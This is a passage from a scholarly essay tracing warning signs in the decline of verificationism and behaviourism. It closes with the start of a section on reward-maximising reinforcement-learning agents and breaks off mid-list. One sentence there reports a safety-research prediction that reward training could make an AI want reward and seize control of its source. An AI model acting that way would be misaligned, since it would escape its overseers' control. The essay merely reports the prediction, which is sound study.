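By 1931 Schlick had answered that laws are instructions for forming statements, not statements themselves. On this view "Arsenic is poisonous" is only an instruction for arriving at predictions such as "This man, who has swallowed arsenic, will fall ill," and is neither true nor false. Carnap, the mathematician Hans Hahn and the sociologist Otto Neurath rejected this. By 1932 Carnap was again treating laws as meaningful, as long as people could deduce something observable from them.

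Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, went further and argued that nobody can conclusively verify any statement about the world, even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table." We can look at the sheet, touch it and do chemical tests, but the statement always implies further predictions that we have not checked, so we can only confirm it more and more. Carnap called a sentence confirmable if we know what would confirm it, and testable if we also know a procedure for finding out. He set out four possible requirements, depending on whether sentences must be testable or merely confirmable, and whether completely or only partly. He preferred the weakest, partial confirmability, and thought it still excluded metaphysics. He admitted that it was not yet clear whether anyone could measure degrees of confirmation numerically.

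### Ayer's two criteria

Also in 1936, A. J. Ayer, an English philosopher who had attended the group's meetings, published *Language, Truth and Logic*, which made the doctrine popular in Britain. He too stopped requiring conclusive verification. He proposed that a statement S is factual if some observation statement O follows from S together with other premises, but not from those premises alone.

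The other premises are there for a good reason, since a theory about electrons predicts nothing observable without assumptions about the instruments. But Ayer put no limit on what they could be. Let S be "The Absolute is lazy" ("the Absolute" was some philosophers' name for reality as a whole) and let O be "This is red." Then:

1. If S, then O. (the other premise)
2. S.
3. Therefore, O.

Line 1 doesn't yield O without line 2, so "The Absolute is lazy" counts as factual. The same argument works for any other metaphysical statement. The University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Verificationism* (2011) credit the objection to Isaiah Berlin, who published a paper on verification in 1938–39.

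Ayer accepted that his definition admitted everything, and in the second edition of 1946 he replaced it with two new ones:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails another observation statement that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of these premises must be analytic, or directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

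This stops Berlin's trick because "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" is no longer an acceptable premise. No observation follows from it until someone adds a claim about the Absolute.

### Church's proof

In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church reviewed the second edition and showed that the new definitions were nearly as permissive as the old one. He needed only three observation statements, none of which entails another, such as "This is red" (O₁), "This is round" (O₂) and "This is sweet" (O₃). For any statement S, he formed the compound

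F = (not-O₁ and O₂) or (O₃ and not-S)

The proof then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that F and O₁ are both true. O₁ contradicts the first half of F, so the second half must be true, and O₃ follows.
2. O₁ alone does not entail O₃. So F is directly verifiable.
3. Now suppose that F and S are both true. S contradicts the second half of F, so the first half must be true, and O₂ follows.
4. If F alone does not entail O₂, then S has helped a directly verifiable premise to entail an observation statement. So S is indirectly verifiable.
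5. If F alone does entail O₂, then each half of F must entail it. In particular, "O₃ and not-S" entails O₂.
6. O₃ alone does not entail O₂. So not-S is directly verifiable.

Step 6 concerns not-S rather than S. The University of Notre Dame notes move from not-S to S by assuming that the negation of a directly verifiable statement is also verifiable. Ayer's definitions do not state this assumption, although most positivists would have wanted it. Its absence makes little difference to metaphysics, because steps 5 and 6 apply only when not-S has observable consequences of its own. If "The Absolute is not lazy" has none, then step 4 applies, and "The Absolute is lazy" passes Ayer's test without any further assumption.

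Carl Hempel, who had studied with the Vienna group in 1929, found a simpler fault. Under Ayer's definitions, if a statement S is verifiable, so is "S and N" for any statement N, because the longer statement entails everything that S entails. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" therefore counts as verifiable.

### Hempel's reviews and later repairs

Hempel reviewed the series of attempts in two papers. At the start of the first, *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950), he still described the criterion as part of contemporary empiricism. After going through the failures, he suggested that a sentence has cognitive meaning if it can be translated into an "empiricist language", whose basic descriptive words all stand for observable things. Such a language has no word for the Absolute, so nobody can write F in it, and Church's proof cannot start.

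But then somebody has to decide which words are observational and find a place for terms like "electrical field", which physicists need but nobody can define by simple observations. According to Uebel, Hempel became much more radical between his 1950 paper and its 1951 successor, concluding that only larger pieces of discourse, or whole theories, have empirical significance. In 1965 he made significance a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* lists his four standards: how clear a theory is, how much it explains and predicts, how simple it is, and how well the evidence confirms it. These standards are sensible, but they do not draw a line between science and nonsense.

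Other philosophers kept trying to repair Ayer's version. In 1950–51 R. Brown and J. Watling proposed that deleting any part of a compound statement must change which verifiable statements follow from it. This was meant to keep idle parts like "The Absolute is lazy" out of verifiable compounds. But people can apply the condition only if they already know which statements are verifiable. Decades later Crispin Wright amended Ayer's second criterion again, and Uebel cites a 2001 paper by Yi against Wright's version.

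Some recent philosophers have returned to Carnap's work. In 1956 he proposed a criterion for theoretical terms in artificial languages, which James Justus updated in 2014. In 2017 Sebastian Lutz derived a criterion for theoretical sentences from related work by Carnap. Like Hempel's translation test, a test for individual terms can in principle exclude "the Absolute" before anyone uses it in a compound sentence. But it must still admit "electron", which was the original difficulty.

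Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, defends a version in which whether a sentence is meaningful depends on the choice of language and probabilities. Using probabilities helps against Church's objection. Suppose the test is whether some observation would change a statement's probability. If no observation changes the probability of "The Absolute is lazy", putting that sentence in a compound with "This is red" doesn't change that. But Hempel's conjunction would still pass, because seeing something red makes "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" more probable. Leitgeb also acknowledges that two people who start with different probabilities can disagree about which sentences are meaningful.

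Philosophers can therefore avoid Church's result by restricting the vocabulary or by making the verdict relative. But neither method provides the test the positivists had hoped for, one that a metaphysician could not escape by choosing another language.

### What the criterion excluded

Ayer attacked the language of metaphysics because finding a flaw in a metaphysician's argument does not show that its conclusion is false. He tried to show instead that metaphysical sentences are meaningless. He still counted claims that were merely hard to check as meaningful. In 1936 no rocket could take anyone to see whether there were mountains on the far side of the moon, but Ayer knew what observation would settle the question. He could not conceive of any observation that would settle whether the Absolute is capable of evolution and progress.

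This allowance for what people could verify in principle protected him from Comte's mistake about the stars, since it didn't depend on the instruments of the time. But it didn't help anyone making claims about things beyond all observation. *Verifiability Principle* lists "Reality is spiritual" and "God created the world for the fulfillment of his purpose" among the sentences that were meaningless under the criterion. Hempel's 1950 paper likewise rejected as meaningless the talk of "vital forces" that some biologists had used to explain living things.

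The positivists objected to the idea that moral judgements state facts of a special, unobservable kind. "Stealing is wrong" is not true by definition, and no observation seems to establish it. Many positivists thought that people who say it are expressing an attitude, and that the sentence has "emotive" meaning even though it is neither true nor false.

Schlick's favourite model for this kind of analysis was Einstein's definition of simultaneity. But Einstein's opponents shared his grounds for dismissing their view, while a theologian who believes in a God beyond observation does not share the positivists' grounds. Mystics pose a different difficulty, because some of them can describe the training that leads to an experience of the unity of all things and invite a critic to try it. Ayer once answered that the experiences may well occur, but that there are no grounds for thinking they bear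 on any statement of fact, to which the mystic can reply that Ayer has refused to do the experiment.

### The criterion applied to itself

A well-known objection is that the verification criterion fails its own test. Under the criterion, a sentence is meaningful only if it is analytic or verifiable, so the criterion itself must be analytic, verifiable or meaningless. If it is analytic, it may only record how positivists choose to use the word "meaningful". If it is an empirical claim about how everyone uses the word, it needs evidence, but many people think they understand sentences that it excludes.

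It is hard to say who first raised this objection. Wittgenstein had come close in 1921, when he wrote at the end of his *Tractatus* that anyone who understood him would recognize its propositions as nonsensical. Roman Ingarden criticized verificationism at a congress in Prague in 1934, but Uebel cites him for a different objection, which Margaret MacDonald had also made in 1933–34. They argued that people must understand a sentence before they can look for ways to verify it. Schlick accepted this but replied that to understand a sentence is to know what would verify it.

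The positivists had two incompatible answers to the charge of self-refutation. Schlick wrote in 1936 that the criterion simply describes how people actually give meaning to sentences, in everyday life and in science. That makes it an empirical claim, and nobody had done the research to support it. In the second part of *Testability and Meaning* (1937), Carnap preferred to state empiricism as "a proposal or requirement" about the language of science. A proposal is neither true nor false, so it doesn't need to be verified.

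Carnap's answer works, but it makes the criterion a much weaker argument against metaphysics, because a theologian who declines a proposal has not made a mistake. Carnap could still say that scientists would be better off with an empiricist language, and he may have been right, but people who were not trying to do science had no reason to adopt it.

### Dating the signs

The date when philosophers gave up the criterion is partly a matter of judgement. Uebel quotes Scott Soames's view that Church's 1949 refutation of Ayer's second version ended the attempts to define meaningfulness by verifiability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to Hempel's 1965 essay, and Misak, in *Verificationism*, describes the doctrine as dominant from the 1930s to the 1960s. The lead times below therefore run to a date between 1949 and 1965.

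| Sign | First visible | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing questions as meaningless | 1928 | 21 to 37 years |
| Redefining the target | 1931 | 18 to 34 years |
| Repeated patching | 1946 | 3 to 19 years |
| Declining tolerance of anomalies | Not seen | None |

The dismissal of questions was visible from the start, in the title of Carnap's 1928 essay *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy*. This early sign was of limited use, because the positivists devised the verification criterion to dismiss questions and would have dismissed just as many with a sound one. An observer in 1928 could have learned more by asking why a metaphysician should accept the grounds for dismissal.

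Schlick's treatment of laws in 1931 is the clearest case of redefining the target. He saved the criterion by deciding that laws, the most obvious counterexamples, were not statements, much as Delta saved Euler's formula by deciding that a hollow cube was not a polyhedron. But Carnap, Hahn and Neurath rejected the move almost immediately, so only part of the group showed the sign. The positivists also came to speak of "cognitive" meaning, a qualification they had often left out in the early years. They announced this narrowing, and it misled only people who took a sentence without cognitive meaning to be gibberish.

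Patching became visible surprisingly late. Carnap's return to a looser criterion in 1932 dealt with the problem of laws, but it also agreed with how scientists test laws and with what he had said in 1928. Ayer's first criterion dealt with the same problem. His second, in 1946, responded to a new counterexample, and Brown and Watling responded to another in 1950–51. Someone who regarded two patches as a pattern would have had a warning in 1946, while someone who waited for a third would have had it only after Church's review.

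Political events also make the lead times uncertain. The Vienna group was breaking up during the debate. Hahn died in 1934, a deranged student shot Schlick dead in 1936, and the Nazis and the war drove most of the others into exile. In his introduction to the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959), Ayer says the movement lost its cohesion after this.

At least one disagreement ended this way without a proper debate. Schlick thought that a sentence was verifiable if its verification was logically possible, and that "I shall survive my death" therefore passed, since one could verify it by waiting until after death. Carnap required that the laws of nature allow people to carry out the test, and Uebel doubts that Carnap would have agreed about survival. Uebel also thinks that only Schlick's murder prevented them from discussing the difference in public. A debate that stops for such a reason gives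 no evidence about whether the criterion is right.

### Was the question ever closed?

The missing fourth sign supports a more favourable reading of the episode. The positivists were unusually willing to publish evidence against themselves. In 1936 Carnap listed five empiricist critics of the verifiability requirement, including Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and said they were right in several respects. Ayer admitted in his second edition that the first had failed. Hempel, who belonged to the movement, wrote the standard account of what was wrong with its criterion. Jeffrey says in *Philosophical Essays, Early and Late* that "a certain morale and discipline", rather than any doctrine, defined the movement for its members. He recalls Neurath's comparison of them to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea.

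This reading is right about the wording of the criterion, which was open to revision throughout. But Carnap also wrote in 1936 that the task was to modify the requirement of verifiability, not reject it entirely. He said empiricists seemed to agree fully that the meaning of a sentence is more or less closely connected with how people might verify or confirm it. They could find fault with any particular version of the criterion without reopening the question of whether that connection exists.

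The positivists had also decided in advance that metaphysics must fail the test. When Berlin showed that Ayer's first criterion admitted "The Absolute is lazy", Ayer concluded that the criterion was wrong and changed it, without considering whether the sentence might mean something. This was reasonable for a sentence that philosophers had made up to sound silly, but the positivists treated serious claims about God or moral facts in the same way. They chose their criterion on the assumption that such claims were meaningless, so it could not be independent evidence that they were.

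The closure was visible in how the positivists treated the questions their criterion excluded, though their treatment of the criterion itself looked healthy. The closure persisted even after some of the confidence in the criterion had faded. In 1959, Ayer reported that English philosophers now treated the metaphysician "no longer as a criminal but as a patient". They had become curious about why he said such strange things, but not necessarily about whether any of them were true.

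## Behaviourism: which signs were visible, and when

In 1935 Hempel extended verificationism to psychology. He argued that "Paul has a toothache" is short for a list of things people could check: Paul weeps, he says "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is wrong, a dentist finds a decayed tooth, and his blood pressure and nervous system change in certain ways. This is logical behaviourism, the doctrine that statements about minds mean the same as statements about behaviour and the body. Philosophers held this doctrine, while psychologists who called themselves behaviourists mostly made other claims, so a warning sign in one version of behaviourism is not evidence against the others.

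### Watson, Hull and Skinner

John Watson launched behaviourism in 1913 with a proposal about method. At the time, many psychologists relied on introspection, in which trained observers described their own experience. Watson wanted psychologists to abandon it and aim to predict and control behaviour. His best argument was that introspection could not settle disputes. Laboratories disagreed about whether people can think without mental images, for example, and anyone who failed to reproduce a result was likely to be told that their observers lacked training. A psychologist can accept Watson's proposal, known as methodological behaviourism, and still believe that people have inner lives.

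Clark Hull, at Yale, wanted a theory with postulates and equations, as in physics. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, he aimed to predict the exact probability of each response on each trial. He used unobservable quantities, such as habit strength, but tried to tie each one to observable events.

B. F. Skinner saw little value in theories of this kind. He studied how the consequences of an action change how often an animal repeats it. He called his position radical behaviourism, and he did not deny private events. He wrote in 1945 that his toothache was just as physical as his typewriter. He wanted to know how a child learns to say "my tooth hurts" from parents who cannot feel the pain, and he answered that the parents go by public signs, such as a swollen jaw. He objected to psychologists who explain an action by a thought without asking what produced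 the thought.

In *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, Abramson (2013) complains that introductory textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourist positions and leave out neobehaviourists such as Hull.

### Learning without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found any and improved only a little. The third group found food only from the eleventh day on. Its errors then dropped sharply over the next few runs, until it did at least as well as the group that had always found food.

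If food at the end of the maze gradually strengthens the habit of turning the right way, one or two meals should not have had the same effect as ten. Tolman concluded that the rats had already been learning the layout but had no reason to show it until there was food. He called this latent learning, and thought that rats form something like a map. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes him as the figurehead of a rebellion, from 1932, against the view that learning consists of links between stimuli and responses. Tolman was still a behaviourist, and he inferred the map from the rats' behaviour.

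The rats that found no food still improved slightly, and *Tell me why* suggests that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. The experiment therefore does not prove that animals can learn without any reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* reviews 48 introductory textbooks from 1948 to 2004 and lists the claim that it does among their persistent errors.

Hull did have to change his theory. In 1943 his basic equation was

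E = H × D

where E is the tendency to respond, H is the strength of the habit and D is drive, such as hunger. The size of the reward mattered only because it set the level to which the habit could grow. That made sudden changes hard to explain, and Leo Crespi had already found one in 1942. When he cut rats' reward from 256 small pieces of food to 16, they slowed down within a few runs, to below the speed of rats that had always received 16. In his last books, published in 1951 and 1952, Hull used

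E = H × D × V × K

where V stands for the intensity of the stimulus and K for the size of the incentive. Suppose that H is 0.8 and that D and V are both 1. If finding food raises K from 0.1 to 0.9, E jumps from 0.08 to 0.72 although the habit has not changed. Hull could now say that Tolman's rats had formed habits for the small reward of leaving the maze, and that food supplied the missing incentive.

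Hull added factors because of awkward results, but there are reasons to doubt that K was just a patch. It helped with both Crespi's rats and Tolman's, and everyone already knew that animals work harder for more food. It also led to a disagreement that experimenters could test. Kenneth Spence, Hull's most prominent ally, later preferred E = H × (D + K). For a rat with no drive, Hull's equation gives no tendency to respond, however good the food, whereas Spence's gives some. De Jonquières's rule about planes never had a competitor of this sort. Sigmund Koch made the more serious complaint in a long 1954 critique, where he argued that Hull had tied his hidden quantities to observations much less firmly than he claimed. If Koch was right, Hull had more freedom to adjust the theory than a count of its symbols would suggest.

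Psychologists treated latent learning as an open problem for twenty years. Spence and Ronald Lippitt even produced some of the best evidence for it. Four times a day for a week, their rats explored a Y-shaped maze while neither hungry nor thirsty, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. When the experimenters later made some rats hungry and others thirsty, the hungry ones tended to go left on the first trial and the thirsty ones right. In 1946 Spence and Lippitt reported a similar experiment in which thirsty rats apparently failed to learn where the food was. The American Psychological Association elected Hull its president for 1936 and Tolman for 1937.

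Tolman's opponents also had reason to be cautious. In 1946 he and his colleagues reported that when rats' usual route to food was blocked, they chose a new path that led more or less straight to it. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat this, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting.

### Raccoons, chickens and sweet water

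Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, left the university to train animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success, but some animals stopped doing what brought them food. Gradowski's *From fringe to mainstream* quotes several of their cases. The Brelands wanted chickens to stand still on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds began to scratch the floor. The Brelands gave up and exhibited them as dancing chickens. A raccoon learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting it go into a container. When it had two coins, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time and dipped them in and out of the container. The rubbing got worse even though it only delayed the food.

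By the usual principles, an action that postpones a reward should become weaker. The Brelands thought that the animals were drifting towards the way their species handles food in the wild. They concluded that nobody can understand or control an animal's behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and habitat. The American Psychological Association's journal, *American Psychologist*, published their paper even though most of the evidence was anecdotal, with few numbers and no control groups.

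John Garcia found a more exact anomaly by accident while studying the effects of radiation at a naval laboratory. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where it came from glass. He suspected that they disliked the taste of the plastic because they associated it with feeling ill. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* adds that the rats seldom avoided the chamber itself.

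In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966), each lick at a spout gave a thirsty rat sweet water and set off a light and a noise. Garcia and Koelling then made some rats ill, with X-rays or an injection of lithium, and gave others electric shocks to their feet. After repeating the procedure several times, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

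| Punishment | Sweet taste alone | Light and noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Strong avoidance | Little avoidance |
| Shock | Little avoidance | Strong avoidance |

The crossover makes the experiment convincing. Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that it cannot be due to tastes being easier to notice than lights, or to illness being a worse punishment than shock, because either difference would favour the same cue or the same punishment throughout. Learning theorists had generally assumed that any cue an animal can perceive will serve as a signal for any outcome, and that the outcome has to follow almost immediately. But in a second 1966 paper, Garcia, Koelling and Frank Ervin reported that rats learned to avoid sweet water nearly as well when illness came 30 minutes later.

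### How journals treated Garcia

Garcia described his difficulties in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, his 1980 address on receiving an award from the American Psychological Association. He said that he and his colleagues had published some 20 papers over about a decade without a rejection. Then several journals refused the paper on cues, and two refused the one on delay. Some referees thought he had used too many treatments, and others thought he had used too few. *Psychonomic Science*, a less prestigious journal, eventually published both papers.

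*Conditioned aversion to saccharin resulting from exposure to gamma radiation* (Garcia, Kimeldorf and Koelling, 1955) appeared in *Science* on 22 July 1955, eleven years before the trouble started, so journals were evidently willing to print the basic finding. Gradowski argues that the difference lay in how Garcia presented it. In 1957 he and Donald Kimeldorf had called their results "consistent with accepted concepts of conditioning", whereas the 1966 papers openly attacked those concepts. This is plausible, but the 1966 experiments were also new and had different weaknesses, so the comparison cannot show how much the wording mattered.

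Gradowski also says that mainstream journals, including *Science*, kept rejecting Garcia's work through the 1960s and 1970s. They may have rejected many papers, but they accepted some too. *Science* had refused the original studies, but Garcia recalls that it promptly accepted two follow-ups. It published one on delay in 1967 and one on cues in 1968, and Domjan considers the cue study less well controlled than the one *Science* had turned down. The *Journal of Comparative and Physiological Psychology*, which had refused both 1966 papers, published related experiments by Sam Revusky in 1968 and Paul Rozin in 1969. A field determined to suppress the anomaly would probably not have published these studies.

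The best evidence of hostility is a letter from the time. William Estes, who edited the latter journal, passed on a referee's complaints about the design of the delay study and its lack of "general theoretical relevance". When Garcia objected, Estes answered that he was not sure Garcia knew the relevant Polish and Russian research, as the referee did. The remark about theoretical relevance is hard to defend, since the study contradicted one of the field's main assumptions. Rozin told Gradowski that Estes later called the rejection his biggest mistake as an editor. This evidence is second-hand and decades late, but it reports an admission by the editor responsible.

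The criticisms of the design were stronger than Garcia's defenders acknowledge. One was that illness alone might make rats avoid sweet water, whether or not they had drunk it beforehand, an effect called pseudoconditioning. In 1981 Van Miller and Domjan found that illness did make rats wary of an unfamiliar sweet taste for a short time, while shock made them wary of lights and noises. Garcia and Koelling's 1966 study found the same pattern and had no control groups to rule out pseudoconditioning. Gradowski dismisses the objection because healthy rats prefer sweet water, but the objection was about rats that had been ill.

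Miller and Domjan then ran the missing control. Each rat tasted sweet water or saw a flash of light once. In the punished groups, illness or shock followed immediately and the other punishment came a day later, so every rat in those groups experienced both. On the sixth day, rats almost completely avoided the taste if illness had immediately followed it, and the light if shock had. The other two combinations had no visible effect. The results confirmed Garcia's effect, but it had taken fifteen years to fill the gap that his critics had correctly identified in his evidence.

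Anecdotes are harder to weigh. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls a major learning theorist who thought Garcia's findings no more likely than bird droppings in a cuckoo clock. Gradowski quotes a coarser version from a 1987 letter, which attributes the remark to a researcher who had worked on delayed reinforcement for years. Neither source names him, and both may go back to the same conversation or rumour. Seligman had also taken Garcia's side, and says he was criticised for it.

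Garcia offers one comparison that could reveal a double standard. In 1946 Edwin Guthrie and George Horton put cats in a box whose door opened when a cat touched a pole. The cats kept rubbing against the pole in the same way, and textbooks presented this as learning, although the experiment had no control group. In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard found that cats rub against the pole even when this doesn't open the door, just as pet cats greet people by rubbing against their legs. Garcia's critics demanded controls that nobody had demanded of Guthrie and Horton for thirty years. The contrast is telling, but Garcia chose the two cases, and it would take many more to establish how psychologists usually behaved.

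It is also not clear that tolerance for anomalies had declined. Tolman's anomalies had received a long and serious hearing a generation earlier, but Tolman was a professor at Berkeley, while Garcia did his first work on taste without a doctorate and held no academic post in the 1960s. Rozin recalls that colleagues who visited Garcia took him for the janitor. The difference in treatment may reflect the two men's status more than a change in the field.

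### Chomsky on "stimulus" and "reinforcement"

In a laboratory, an experimenter can specify a stimulus, such as a light, and a reinforcement, such as a food pellet, before the animal does anything. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner used the same terms for human speech. Noam Chomsky argued in a 1959 review that the terms no longer meant anything definite in that use.

Suppose somebody looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that certain subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said that the picture was hanging too low, that it clashed with the wallpaper, or that it brought back a camping trip. For each response, Skinner would have to name a different property as the stimulus. If we can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, we cannot use it to predict the response. Skinner stretched the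 term "reinforcement" in a similar way, allowing that a speaker can reinforce himself and that a writer can be reinforced by effects on readers who are not yet born. Chomsky thought that calling something reinforcing in this sense meant only that the person likes it or wants it.

Chomsky argued that if Skinner used his terms strictly, there was hardly any evidence that they applied to speech, and if he used them loosely, his account was ordinary talk about wishes and interests in scientific-sounding words. The loose use would be a clear case of substitution, since the authority of the laboratory results would have passed to claims they did not support.

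Behaviour analysts published little in reply to Chomsky's review until 1970, when Kenneth MacCorquodale answered it. He wrote that Skinner had hypothesised that laboratory principles extend to speech, but had not claimed to have proved it. He argued that a remark about a painting also depends on the listener, the conversation so far and the speaker's history, so the fact that many remarks are possible doesn't show that none of them follows a law. He also complained that Chomsky had attacked views Skinner did not hold, such as Hull's theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive.

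Skinner was right about Hull. His answer about the painting is weaker, because a psychologist who can appeal to everything in a speaker's past can explain any remark without being able to predict it. To meet Chomsky's objection, a behaviourist has to specify the conditions before the speaker responds. Behaviour analysts have sometimes done this, mainly in teaching children with little speech. Skinner distinguished asking for a thing from naming it because different conditions control them, which suggests that a child who has learned to name a biscuit may still be unable to ask for one. Experimenters have found such cases. Skinner's terms therefore supported some testable predictions outside animal experiments, though far fewer than a theory of language needs.

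### Defining belief by behaviour

Logical behaviourism had a separate difficulty, which Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both set out in books of 1957. A logical behaviourist might say that Anna's belief that it will rain is a disposition to take an umbrella when she goes out. But someone who likes getting wet can have the same belief and leave the umbrella at home, so the behaviour depends on what a person wants as well as what she believes.

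Adding "if she wants to stay dry" doesn't repair the definition, because wanting is also a state of mind that the behaviourist has to define. Perhaps Anna wants to stay dry if she would take an umbrella whenever she believed it would rain. But then the definitions of the belief and the desire depend on each other. Adding more behaviour doesn't help, because what Anna does in any situation depends on what she wants and what else she believes, including whether she thinks the object in the hall is an umbrella.

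This argument is more powerful than a single counterexample because it shows how to construct one against any behavioural definition of a belief. If the belief stays the same but a desire changes, the behaviour changes. The argument explains why every patch of that kind will fail, so an observer did not have to wait for a run of failed patches, as was necessary with definitions of knowledge.

Functionalists later accepted the circularity and defined beliefs and desires together, by how they combine with one another and with perception to produce behaviour. But they treat both as inner states that cause what people do, which logical behaviourists had hoped to avoid. The argument does not affect Hull's equations or Skinner's experiments, since neither man needed a definition of belief.

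### What learning theorists kept

Garcia never claimed to have overthrown the theory of conditioning. In his award address he said that the classic principles were not wrong, only unnecessary for some kinds of learning, and in 2005 he recalled in *Conditioned Taste Aversions* that his effects "limited" the laws. Gradowski agrees that the experiments ended the claim that these principles covered everything, and that conditioning survived.

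Theorists absorbed other anomalies into a better theory. Leon Kamin first taught rats that a tone meant a shock, then presented the tone and a light together before the same shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the light, although it came just before the shock every time. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only as much as an outcome surprises them:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

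Here ΔV is the change in the strength of a cue, α depends on the cue, β depends on the outcome, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. If the tone already has strength λ, the bracket is zero, so the light gains no strength.

This equation cannot produce Garcia's crossover. If rats learn more about taste than about light when illness follows, α must be larger for taste, and then they should also learn more about taste when shock follows. To fit the crossover, a theorist has to let the rate of learning depend on the particular pairing of cue and outcome. This is a patch, but there is an independent reason for it. Garcia and Koelling had suggested that natural selection would favour animals that connect illness with taste and smell, since those senses test what is about to enter the body. Later experiments by George Gemberling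 and Domjan found the bias in one-day-old rats, which supports the idea that it does not come from experience.

By 1972, about a decade after the Brelands' paper, psychologists generally accepted that biology constrains what animals can learn, but their habits changed less. Seligman had hoped his 1970 review would lead researchers to look for differences between species. Ten years later he counted it a failure because they cited it and carried on as before. Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen of some three thousand reports on taste aversion use the full design with both cues and both punishments.

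Skinner wrote in 1983 that nothing in the effect contradicted any part of his analysis. In a narrow sense he was right, because a psychologist can study the consequences of actions without assuming that all cues work equally well. But Garcia remembered a figure in which Skinner showed nearly identical records from three species, and a method that produces such similar records is poorly suited to finding differences between species. Behaviour analysis is still an active field, with its own journals and uses in teaching and therapy, so there is no date at which Skinner's version of behaviourism was abandoned.

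### Dating the signs

| Version | Patching | Redefining the target | Dismissing questions | Declining tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson's | Not seen | 1913, announced | 1913 | Not seen |
| Hull's, and later learning theory | 1951, arguable | Not seen | Not seen | 1966, doubtful |
| Skinner's | Not seen | 1957, disputed | 1953, in part | Not shown |
| Logical | One revision, 1936 | 1935 | 1935 | Not seen |

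In 1953, Skinner called instinct an "explanatory fiction". He had a point, since saying that birds build nests because of a nest-building instinct explains nothing. But his remark discouraged psychologists from asking why some species build nests and others do not, which is a good question. Carnap noticed that if "soluble" means "dissolves whenever it is in water", a match that burned up without ever touching water counts as soluble. In 1936, he replaced such definitions, including those of psychological terms, with looser conditions.

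Hull's approach lost its influence sometime between Koch's critique in 1954 and Spence's death in 1967, so patching appeared 3 to 16 years beforehand. In logical behaviourism, redefinition and dismissal appeared 22 to 32 years before its end, if we date that end between the books of 1957 and Hilary Putnam's well-known statement of functionalism in 1967. The rejections of 1966 came five years after the Brelands published their evidence and only about six years before the general acceptance of biological constraints.

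Watson's ban on questions about experience has the longest lead time. Psychologists began to return to the mind between 1956, when George Miller published his paper on the limits of memory, and 1967, when Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* gave the new field its name, 43 to 54 years after Watson's proposal. Some still followed his rule about evidence. Watson had treated mental images as a hopeless subject because only introspection seemed to reach them. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same solid object from different angles, and timed the answers. People took roughly a second longer for each additional 60 degrees between the two views, as if they were turning one object in their minds at a steady speed. Psychologists still disagree about what this reveals about mental images, but they are arguing about measurements of behaviour.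 Like Comte, Watson was largely right about what kind of evidence was available but wrong about how much it could reveal.

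## Reward-maximising models of agents: which signs are visible

Researchers in reinforcement learning still disagree about whether maximising reward is a good account of what it is to have a goal. An observer today is therefore in roughly the same position as an observer of verificationism in the 1930s, and can record the warning signs before the outcome is known.

A program that learns by reinforcement repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number that the designers' software calculates. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The program's way of choosing actions is its policy, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward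 of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81.

### Three claims about reward

Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis implies that any goal can be expressed as a reward, so that policies that serve the goal better collect more reward.

*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward".

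Some AI safety researchers also predicted that training a capable system with reward would make it want reward for its own sake, perhaps enough to seize control of whatever supplies the reward.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. A school can express the goal of learning French as marks, and the marks may be enough to produce good speakers, but some pupils will care about French and not about marks. Conversely, a system might come to want reward even if some goals can't be expressed as reward.

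It is easy to slide from a claim about what reward can express to a different claim. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) notes that if one also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, the hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. The field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, moves from what reward can express to what motivates agents. In a passage quoted in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), it describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This may be only a loose description of the learning algorithm. Taken literally, it is a claim about every trained system, and no theorem about what reward can express supports it.

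### The theorem

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles whose outcomes are histories. Four of their conditions come from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern on rational choice:

- *Completeness:* of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
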